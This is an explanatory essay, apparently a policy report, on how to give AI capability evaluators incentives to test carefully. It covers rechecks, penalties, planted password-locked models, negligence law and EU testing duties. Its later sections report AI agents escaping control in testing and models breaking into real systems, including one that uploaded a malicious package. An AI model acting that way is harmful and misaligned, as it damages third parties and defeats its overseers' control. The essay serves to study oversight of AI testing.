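The team might rerun Pell's own test with the same instructions, tools and token limit. If Pell invented its results or threw away successful attempts, the new results will probably differ from the reported ones. But the rerun will be no more thorough than the original test. If Pell's attacks failed because they ran out of tokens, ten more attacks with the same limit will probably fail too, and the rerun will appear to confirm a misleading report.

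A new attempt with stronger methods can expose shallow elicitation. The team could try the methods that Pell passed up in its third week, such as raising the token limit. If one of them quickly produces a working attack, Pell should probably have tried it. That omission is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a failed rerun, because an honest evaluator can miss a good idea.

Repeating every evaluation would be expensive, so a checker would pick a random sample. The checker could be a public institute, a rival evaluator or a regulator such as the European Commission, which already has the power to test models itself.

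### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a checker repeats a share *s* of all evaluations. A check faults careless work with probability *d* and wrongly faults careful work with probability *f*. An evaluator that fails a check receives a penalty *P*.

A careless evaluator expects to pay *sdP* and a careful one *sfP*, so carelessness adds *s*(*d* − *f*)*P* to the expected penalty. If carelessness saves *K*, the threat works when

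*s*(*d* − *f*)*P* ≥ *K*

As before, skipping the third week's search saves Pell $30,000. If the checker samples 10% of evaluations, catches 60% of careless work and wrongly faults 5% of careful work, the penalty must be at least $30,000 / (0.1 × (0.60 − 0.05)), or about $545,000, to offset that saving. That is nearly twice Pell's fee.

Few small nonprofits could pay this much. If Pell can lose only its $300,000 fee, the checker has to sample 18% of evaluations instead of 10%. If Pell can lose only a final payment of $50,000, the threat of losing it does not deter poor work, even if the checker repeats every evaluation.

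A funder could instead reward evaluators that pass a check. The reward would also have to be about $545,000, and with 10% sampling it would cost the funder about $52,000 per careful evaluation. An evaluator that works without a fee, as METR does, might care more about losing access to future models than about money. But cutting off its access would remove scarce expertise, and a developer might welcome the exclusion of a stubborn evaluator.

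Large penalties can also weaken the checker's motivation to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime to AI models that check one another. In its basic model, the auditor weighs the reward for catching misconduct against the effort of looking. Higher penalties deter misconduct at first, which leaves less to catch, so the auditor looks less often. In equilibrium, a higher penalty reduces auditing without reducing misconduct. A checker of AI evaluations could avoid this by committing to a sampling rate in advance, like the inspectors in Gao and colleagues' model.

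People also respond to checks less uniformly than the formula implies. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied call-center employees who asked for donations and earned more if they reported more pledges. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to catch invented pledges, and the researchers varied how much checking the employees thought was happening. Many employees cheated more when checking seemed rarer, but a substantial share did not. Whether they did was related to how well they thought the company treated them. Some of Pell's testers would work carefully under a much smaller threat, though a checker may not know which ones.

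### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors apparently often skipped measurements.

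*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a version of this system with four new features and left the rest in the old one.

| Change | How it worked | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random | None |
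| Central payment | A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year | None |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Tentative: after a recent back-check, auditors also reported more accurately at factories in the old system |
| Accuracy pay, in the second year | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped when this pay began |

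Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported that 7% of readings exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better firms cannot fully explain the improvement.

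Average factory pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator, cut their pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could collect the higher fee without doing any extra work. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors would still have a reason to skip it.

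Paying auditors for accuracy probably wasn't the main reason their reports became more truthful. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, but the best and worst rates of pay differed by only 17,500. Reports had also become more truthful in the first year, when accuracy had no stated effect on pay. Auditors may have feared losing their place in the program or their license, and they no longer had to please the factory. This is encouraging for AI testing, where large fines are impractical.

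Under the pay rule, back-checks of a few readings determined what an auditor earned for all its audits. A funder of AI evaluations could similarly spread a penalty across an evaluator's contracts. If Pell had ten contracts and failed a check on one, the funder could cut each fee by about $55,000. The total penalty would still be about $545,000, but Pell would be more likely to be able to pay it.

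Gujarat's checkers had a big advantage over anyone checking Pell, because they could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and get a meaningful reading whether the factory was clean or dirty. Their main task was to catch invented numbers, and repeating a measurement is a good way to do that. The experiment therefore supports rerunning AI tests to catch false reports, but it is weaker evidence that fresh attempts would improve elicitation.

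Repeating an evaluation gives a clear answer only if the repeat finds a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, where one model in twenty is dangerous, even a checker that never missed a capability would overturn only about 4% of a careless evaluator's reassuring verdicts and 1% of a careful one's. If Pell paid a penalty only when a check overturned its verdict, *d* − *f* would be three percentage points, and the penalty would have to be $10 million. To reach the 60% detection rate assumed earlier, the checker would also have to judge how well Pell searched.

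### Planting a danger for the evaluator to find

A checker can make failures much easier to see by planting a test, which means giving the evaluator a model known to have the capability. In the same example, a careful evaluator would find the capability 80% of the time and a careless one 20%. If one job in ten were a planted test, a penalty of $500,000 for missing the capability would be enough, instead of $10 million. That is still a large penalty, and a careful evaluator would have to pay it after one planted test in five.

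Planted tests address an old problem in economics. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, considers a monitor whose observations are private and take effort. If workers almost always behave well, the monitor can report that all is well without checking. Rahman proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the principal secretly makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them. In Gujarat, the researchers didn't need to plant anything, because pollution already varied and they could measure it themselves.

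Forensic laboratories have used planted tests. Accredited laboratories must test their analysts, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that this may inflate their accuracy, because people may behave differently during a test and the materials don't look like ordinary casework. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to checking an instrument's calibration. An instrument that fails the check shouldn't be trusted, though one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field.

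The Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock cases into its ordinary work in 2015. Its quality team studied each section's workflow so that the mock cases would look real (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). By 2018, the team had submitted 973 samples across six sections. Analysts had completed 901 of them and recognized only 51 as tests.

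As with practice models, some planted cases should contain nothing to find. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, 89 of the 317 planted samples contained no alcohol, so a laboratory that reported alcohol in every sample would have failed.

The firearms results show that an examiner can avoid errors without being much help. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners made 570 determinations in 51 mock cases and gave no unsatisfactory answers. But they answered "inconclusive" for 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Some of those answers may have been sensible, since damaged bullets can be hard to match. An AI evaluator that wrote "we could not rule out the capability" about every model would also never be wrong. Whoever scores a planted test therefore has to count vague verdicts separately from correct ones.

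Tamarind could test Pell by supplying a password-locked model, one trained to hide an ability, and presenting it as an ordinary job. But Tamarind would have to keep the test secret, and a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator might warn Pell. A fake evaluation would also cost as much as a real one. A cheaper test would be to hide one transcript of a successful attack, or one with a broken tool, among the 400 that Pell's testers are supposed to examine. This would test whether they read carefully, but not whether they could find a new attack.

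### Why a careful evaluator can fail a check

Language models can behave differently on each attempt. Suppose each attack on Pell's network has a 7% chance of success. A team that makes ten attempts will have no successes about half the time. If two teams each make ten attempts, about a quarter of the time the first will have no successes and the second will have at least one, even if both are careful.

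Suppose Pell reported no successes in ten attempts and the new team got four. If both teams had really run the same test, all four successes would fall in the new team's batch only about 4% of the time. With three successes, that rises to about 11%, so chance would be a more plausible explanation. Even a single success shows that the model can carry out the attack, so the checker should correct the verdict at once, but penalizing Pell requires stronger evidence.

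The new team may not be able to test the same model, because Tamarind may have updated Tamarind-5 or withdrawn the helpful-only version by the time the check begins. After an update, a different result might reflect the change in the model. Gujarat's checkers usually came within about two weeks. A contract could require Tamarind to keep the exact version available for three months, along with the tools and settings Pell used. A hash of the model's files would show whether anyone had changed them.

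Evaluation methods also improve, so a technique discovered in March can make a careful January evaluation look negligent. If hindsight raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30% and the detection rate from 60% to 70%, the necessary penalty would rise from $545,000 to $750,000, and careful evaluators would pay it far more often. To be fair to Pell, the checker could judge the evaluation using only methods that were publicly known when Pell signed the report. The checker could then try the newest methods separately to find out whether the model is dangerous today.

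The cost depends on how much the checker repeats. Pell's ten network attacks cost $6,000 in computing, and all forty tasks cost $45,000. Checking 10% of evaluations would therefore add an average of $600 per evaluation if the checker repeats only the network attacks, or $4,500 if the checker repeats every task, plus staff time. Repeating only the network attacks is good value because the main finding depends on them. A fresh attempt takes more skilled labor, and a complex investigation can cost far more. METR, for example, used about $400,000 in credits at OpenAI.

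### Limiting false accusations

A checker that penalized every failed check would eventually punish most careful evaluators. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a careful evaluator has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty. Waiting for more evidence helps, but a checker that keeps looking at the results and stops when they look bad can still accuse too many innocent evaluators.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) analyzes a similar problem faced by customers of companies that sell access to AI models. Such a company can save money by secretly answering a customer's requests with a cheaper model. Even good models make mistakes, so one bad answer doesn't show the customer that the company has switched. Some simple contracts don't prevent this because the customer can leave at any time. For example, if a customer pays for each success but leaves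 after the first one, the company collects one payment whichever model it uses, so the cheaper model may be more profitable.

The solution is to keep a running score of the evidence:

*M* = (probability of the results so far under poor service) / (probability of the same results under good service)

The customer pays a fixed amount unless *M* exceeds 1/α. By Ville's inequality, a company that provides good service then loses its payment with probability at most α, no matter when the customer leaves.

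The same score could protect Pell. With the detection and false-alarm rates above, a failed check is twelve times as likely after careless work as after careful work (0.6/0.05), and a passed check is 0.42 times as likely (0.4/0.95). The score starts at 1, and the checker multiplies it by 12 after each failure and by 0.42 after each pass. If α is 5%, the checker penalizes Pell only when the score exceeds 20. If Pell fails the first check, the score rises only to 12, but a second failure in a row brings it to 144. A careful Pell has at most a 5% chance of being penalized, however many checks it undergoes.

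Velasevic and colleagues also give a version for checkers who don't know how often careless work would fail. It needs only a promised level of quality. If careful work passes at least 95% of checks, the checker could multiply the score by 5.75 after a failure and by 0.75 after a pass, and the 5% guarantee would still hold. The guarantee would no longer hold if newer methods made careful work fail more often than promised.

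This protection requires a larger penalty for evaluators, just as a lower α in the paper's contracts requires the customer to offer a larger payment. Suppose Pell does twenty evaluations a year and the checker repeats two. If each failed check costs Pell about $545,000, Pell has about a 10% chance of paying a penalty in a given year even when it is careful. If the checker instead uses the score and resets it each year, Pell pays only when it fails both checks, and that chance falls to 0.25%. But the penalty must then be about $1.7 million to deter Pell from being careless all year.

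Even that penalty would not deter an occasional lapse. If Pell skipped the search in one of its twenty evaluations, it would save $30,000 and add less than $5,000 to its expected penalty.

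## What would count as negligence in testing an AI model?

A court could make Pell pay far more than any checker's penalty, because damages depend on the harm done and not on the evaluator's fee. Most lawsuits over careless work are negligence claims. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care (the level of diligence the law expects), that the breach caused the claimant's loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

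Suppose criminals use Tamarind-5 to shut down a hospital's network six months after Pell's report, and the hospital sues Pell. The hospital could easily prove the damage, but it would also have to prove three harder points: that Pell owed it a duty even though the two had never dealt with each other, that a careful evaluator would have used the third week differently, and that the extra work would have prevented the attack.

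Whether someone has breached their duty of care depends on how they did the work. An evaluator who misses a danger after a diligent search isn't negligent, just as a surgeon isn't negligent when a patient dies after a competent operation.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from an accident in New York harbor. In January 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant had left the evening before. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, *P*, the size of the loss, *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions, *B*. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

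*B* < *P* · *L*

The harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, so an accident was fairly likely, and keeping someone aboard was cheap. The court held that the barge should have had an attendant during daylight working hours.

The expected benefit of more testing is the chance that the model is dangerous, times the added chance of catching the danger, times the harm from missing it. Suppose further elicitation would cost $200,000 and raise the chance of catching a danger by five percentage points, and missing the danger would cause $10 billion of harm. If the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $5 million, so skipping the work is careless. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected benefit is only $50,000, so skipping the work is reasonable.

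The threshold is a probability of 0.04%, or one model in 2,500. Nobody can observe that probability, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100.

A good record can still settle some cases. Two of Pell's ten network attacks ran out of tokens when they were nearly complete. Suppose this is ten times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. An expert who initially put the probability of danger at 0.01% should then raise it to about 0.1%. At that probability, the $200,000 of extra work has an expected benefit of $500,000. Pell also had $15,000 left. If spending it on longer attempts would have raised the chance of catching the danger by the same five percentage points, not spending it was careless at any probability of danger above 0.003%.

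Courts rarely do this arithmetic. They usually tell juries only to compare the defendant with a reasonable person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether the formula defines negligence at all.

### What other evaluators do

A court that can't calculate the right amount of care can ask what is customary. Custom is useful evidence because people in a trade usually know which precautions are worth taking, but a whole trade can be careless. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, although a reliable set was cheap. The court still found the tugs' owners at fault because it considered some precautions so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

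Evaluators may have lagged in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute's token-budget curves suggest that evaluators customarily stopped attempts too early, although longer ones were cheap. An evaluator that relied on that custom today would be in much the same position as the tugs' owner.

Courts defer more to doctors. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, though courts later added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. Many American states also judge doctors largely by professional custom. An exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which eye doctors had not tested a woman for glaucoma in her twenties and early thirties. The profession didn't routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's supreme court still held the doctors negligent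 because the test was simple and harmless and could have saved her sight.

Deference to professional custom makes sense when thousands of independent practitioners have learned from results. AI evaluation has only a handful of organizations, whose staff know one another, and evaluators seldom learn whether a reassuring verdict was right. A "responsible body of opinion" might be one team at a rival evaluator, and the expert witnesses on both sides might be former colleagues. Developers also shape the custom, because if they give every evaluator four weeks, that becomes normal practice whether or not it is enough time.

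*The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that standards for developers are already emerging from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), risk analysis and outside audits. New tools will keep raising the standard. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026, finds that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. One of its examples, according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies and fraud. An evaluator who has 400 long transcripts to review and doesn't use an AI scanner might face the same criticism.

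### To whom does an evaluator owe a duty?

Tamarind hired Pell, so Pell owes Tamarind a duty. But Tamarind may be content with a shallow test, and the contract may cap what it can recover. The people with the strongest reason to sue are not parties to the contract. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, whether they can sue depends on factors such as the relationship between the parties and how much control the defendant had.

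The most relevant case law concerns financial auditors, and it mostly protects them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the certified balance sheet of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue the auditors for negligence, because Judge Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could expose auditors to unlimited claims from strangers. The court allowed a claim for fraud, because auditors who certify accounts without any real basis for believing them may be deceiving the reader. Pell would be at much greater legal risk if it had invented its ten attempts than if it had stopped after ten.

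England's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought a company after reading accounts that showed a profit instead of a loss. The judges held that the law requires audits to help shareholders supervise a company's managers, not to guide investors deciding whether to buy. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors lost money when the computer maker Osborne went bankrupt. California's supreme court ruled that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, but that outsiders can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular kind of transaction.

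Under *Bily*, a bank would have a better claim than the hospital if Pell knew that Tamarind would show the bank the report to win its business. Because a report's purpose matters, an evaluation written to inform a regulator's decision may create no duty to customers who happen to read it.

All three cases concerned lost money, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. Patients injured during the attack on the hospital might therefore succeed where the hospital's claim for lost revenue failed.

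The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how much a certifier's liability can depend on its exact task. PIP, a French manufacturer, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system under European rules, and its inspectors announced their visits in advance. PIP went bankrupt, so women with the implants sued the certifier.

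In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules did not generally require a certifier to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a product might not comply had to take all the steps needed to find out whether it did. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim that year, while the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

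By that reasoning, Pell might have had no general duty to keep searching after its forty tasks, but it would have had to look further because of the two attacks that nearly succeeded. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to carry out surprise audits at least once every five years, so a certifier can no longer argue that it had no duty to do them.

### Would better testing have made a difference?

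A claimant who proves duty and breach must still prove causation. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand thought the tug's crew would have ignored the attendant's complaints about the mooring lines, so the attendant's absence did not cause the barge to break loose. But an attendant aboard would have noticed the damage and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore counted the absence only toward the losses from the sinking.

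The hospital would have to show that a better search would have found the attack, that Tamarind would have acted on the finding, and that the criminals wouldn't have used another model. A court normally asks whether each of these is more likely than not.

Under this rule, an evaluator can avoid liability for work that is negligent under the Hand formula. Suppose Pell's test had a 20% chance of catching the danger, and another $200,000 of elicitation would have raised that to 25%. Given that Pell missed the danger, the chance that the extra work would have caught it is 5/80, or about 6%. At a 1% prior chance of danger, the expected harm prevented by the extra work was 25 times its cost, so skipping it was negligent, but doing it would probably have made no difference to this hospital. If a proper third week would have raised the chance of catching the danger from 20% to 80%, as in the earlier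 bounty example, the chance that it would have caught what Pell missed is 60/80, or 75%, and the hospital could win on this point.

Some courts compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving cancer from 39% to 25%, and Washington's supreme court let the case proceed. The House of Lords refused to allow compensation for a lost chance in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Without a rule that compensates for lost chances, an evaluator could skip many small but worthwhile tasks and never be liable for skipping any of them.

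According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks its model (gets around its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation between the developer's actions and the harm. An evaluator could make the same argument, but it is a weak excuse for someone hired to find out what criminals could do with the model.

### The missing outcome returns

Courts judge whether Pell's methods were negligent only after someone has been hurt. If Tamarind-5 harms nobody, or if nobody traces the harm back to it, no court will examine the third week. A negligence suit therefore requires an observed harm, which is usually missing in AI evaluation.

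Lawyers are already arguing about how far that limit extends. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* discusses whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reports that a group of nonprofits is trying to do so under California's unfair competition law. They have asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. They also say that the dangers have already forced them to divert resources from other work, a claim they presumably make because a court will want to see some present loss.

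Regulators and licensing bodies can enforce a standard of care without proof that anyone was harmed. A medical board can discipline a doctor for careless treatment even if the patient recovers, and American audit inspectors fault an audit without showing that the accounts were wrong.

The economist Donald Wittman analyzed this choice in 1977 as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For example, police can fine drivers for speeding, or courts can make them pay for the crashes they cause. Wittman argued that the choice should depend largely on which is cheaper to monitor. Courts have the advantage of investigating only after something has gone wrong, but this helps little if nobody can detect the harm.

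In 1984 Steven Shavell, another economist, argued that liability works better than regulation when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator does. Liability also costs less to administer, because most careful people never go to court. Regulation works better when those taking the risk couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. An evaluator knows more about its tests than a regulator does, which favors liability, but a small evaluator can't pay for a catastrophe and would seldom be sued.

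Limited assets alone can remove nearly all of the incentive. If Pell is worth $2 million and the prior chance of danger is 1%, the extra elicitation in the Hand example prevents $5 million of expected harm but reduces Pell's own expected losses by only $1,000 (0.01 × 0.05 × $2 million), even if victims always sue and win. Pell would need $400 million in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to justify spending $200,000 on the elicitation.

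A regulator deciding whether Pell was careless still couldn't observe the probability that the model was dangerous, but it could set a number in advance. It might tell evaluators to assume at least a 1% chance of danger for every leading model, much as government agencies use a standard value for a life saved when they compare safety rules. If the number were wrong, every evaluator would do too much or too little testing, but they would know beforehand how much work the regulator expected.

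*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes combining regulation with liability. A company using an AI system would file a record stating how long the system's approval lasts, how closely the company will monitor the system and what the company will do if an alarm sounds. Running the system past the stated date would breach a duty set out in that record, so a court would not have to ask whether the conduct was reasonable. American lawyers call this negligence per se, meaning that breaking a safety rule counts as a breach of duty if the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

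Pell could file a test plan in the same way and promise to rerun any attack that hits its token limit. Breaking that promise would be easy to prove. But a careless evaluator would file a plan that promised little, so someone would have to approve the plans. A plaintiff would still have to prove harm and causation. The paper recommends the combination where harms are observable and advance inspection is costly, but in AI testing only the second condition reliably holds.

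Evaluators don't need a license to test AI models, so there is no license for a licensing body to revoke. The testing laws now in force mainly bind developers. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could provide the missing oversight of evaluators.

### When nobody knows where the line is

If the standard is unclear, evaluators might test too much or too little. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that legal uncertainty can have either effect. Extra care makes a court less likely to find a defendant negligent, which encourages people to take more care than they should. But they may also take too little, because they have some chance of escaping liability for it.

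In this invented example, an evaluator chooses how much to spend on elicitation. It can pay for any harm, and victims always sue. Spending $200,000 is best for society because it minimizes the total of testing costs and expected harm. The last two columns show the evaluator's own expected cost, along with the chance that a court would find it negligent if harm occurred.

| Spending | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society | Evaluator's cost, slightly vague standard | Evaluator's cost, very vague standard |
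|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $450,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 (100%) | $325,000 (50%) |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 (50%) | $335,000 (45%) |
| $300,000 | $230,000 | $530,000 | $312,000 (5%) | $392,000 (40%) |

If the standard for negligence is only slightly vague, the evaluator spends $300,000, because the last $100,000 nearly guarantees that a court won't find it negligent. If the standard is very vague, the evaluator spends $100,000, because more work would hardly change what a court decides.

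AI evaluation is probably closer to the very vague case. Evaluators have little agreed practice and no court decisions to follow, so fear of liability may do little to make them search more thoroughly. It may have more effect on how they word their verdicts, since a vague verdict is hard to sue over.

### Judging the search after a disaster

A judge or jury hearing a negligence case always knows that something went wrong, and people tend to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. This tendency is called hindsight bias. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning them about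 hindsight bias did not help.

The Hand formula is very sensitive to this bias. In the $200,000 example, an evaluator who reasonably estimated the chance of disaster at 0.01% was right to stop. If jurors who have seen the disaster estimate that the earlier chance was 0.1%, the same decision counts as careless.

Timestamped records offer some protection against hindsight. If Pell had written down its estimate and its reasons before submitting its report, a court could examine what Pell knew at the time. The reasons matter more than the estimate, because Pell might write a low number to protect itself. A court could also have experts grade Pell's file among several others without telling them which model later caused harm. An inspector who reads the file soon after the report can't be influenced by a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

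### What the courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether an evaluator was negligent in testing an AI model. Few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts by July, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

The main lawsuits target developers, and several don't rely on negligence. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It calls this a public nuisance and also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. It wants a court order and fines of $2,500 per violation.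 OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. Florida's earlier suit does include negligence, in two of its ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

ComplianceHub reports that a class action over a data breach at Mercor, which had collected personal information from its contractors, also names Delve, a company that helps others show that they meet security standards. Critics accused Delve of filling in most of its reports from templates. Delve disputes this and says that its templates are only starting points, which customers must review and finish themselves, Inc. reports.

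The first case against an evaluator may concern damage done during a test. Irregular, the security company that helped plot the token-budget curves, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. None of the companies answered when asked whether the victims were considering legal action.

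Those victims would have a much simpler case than the hospital suing Pell, because the harm is visible and came directly from the test. Irregular might also be unable to blame the models. Under a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and an evaluator that runs a model in a test has arguably used it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the first attempt to apply that law to the Hugging Face attack, in a suit that OpenAI calls completely without merit.

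## What do current laws and codes require of AI testing?

Courts have not yet settled how much testing is enough, but lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have imposed testing duties. Most of these duties apply to developers, so they apply to an evaluator such as Pell only through its contract.

### The European Union's testing duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes attacking their own models to find weaknesses and documenting those tests. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025.

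The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Developers can sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance some other way.

An appendix to the code's safety chapter sets the rules for testing. Results must be accurate within the test, fairly indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. The code lists large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and detailed inspection of transcripts as ways to show accuracy. Pell would find it hard to defend its testing on those grounds, because it attacked its network ten times and read only 30 of its other 390 transcripts.

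The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimize under-elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it with at least the tools its ordinary users will have.

The testing rules don't quantify the resources of those misusers. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the code's glossary describes a serious outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and an existing attack infrastructure. Ten people working full-time for three months would put in about 5,200 hours, compared with the 240 hours Pell's testers logged. At $600 an attempt, €1 million would pay for more than 1,600 attacks on Pell's network.

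Pell would not have to match those figures, because the code refers to attackers' elicitation abilities, not their budgets. But Pell's testers would have to try what such a group would obviously try, such as raising the token limit after two attacks nearly succeeded.

Testers must also be qualified. Qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used or peer-reviewed test. Testers need adequate access, information, computing power and staff, along with engineers to fix the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. A developer may accept an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff.

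The code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate time for most tests. This is the easiest of these requirements to check. Tamarind gave Pell exactly four weeks, so Pell's test meets it, even though the testers spent the third week tidying tables.

A developer must arrange independent outside tests as well as its own, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. The new model must introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, score no higher on light benchmarks beyond a negligible margin, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Light benchmarks can miss abilities that better elicitation would reveal, so a developer could skip thorough testing because of a low score that the testing would have corrected. This matters less for the leading models, which usually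 score higher than their predecessors and so don't qualify for the exception.

The second exception applies if a developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators, an honest search could easily fail. But a developer could also make its search fail by offering a low fee or harsh publication terms, so a regulator would need to see what the developer offered.

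All of these duties fall on the developer. If Pell's elicitation is inadequate, Tamarind has broken its commitments, but the EU cannot fine Pell. Tamarind therefore has a reason to read Pell's records and to write the code's requirements into the contract, but that reason is weak when the report is reassuring and the release date is close.

### Who decides what "state of the art" means?

The code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so following common practice is not a defense. A developer cannot justify a low token limit by showing that everyone else uses the same one, just as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could not excuse their lack of radios by showing that other tugs lacked them too.

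Read literally, the definition implies that if every developer adopted the most advanced method, that method would become ordinary practice and no longer be at the forefront. All developers can meet the standard at once only if it depends on research rather than on a comparison between developers. The standard then rises whenever someone demonstrates a better method.

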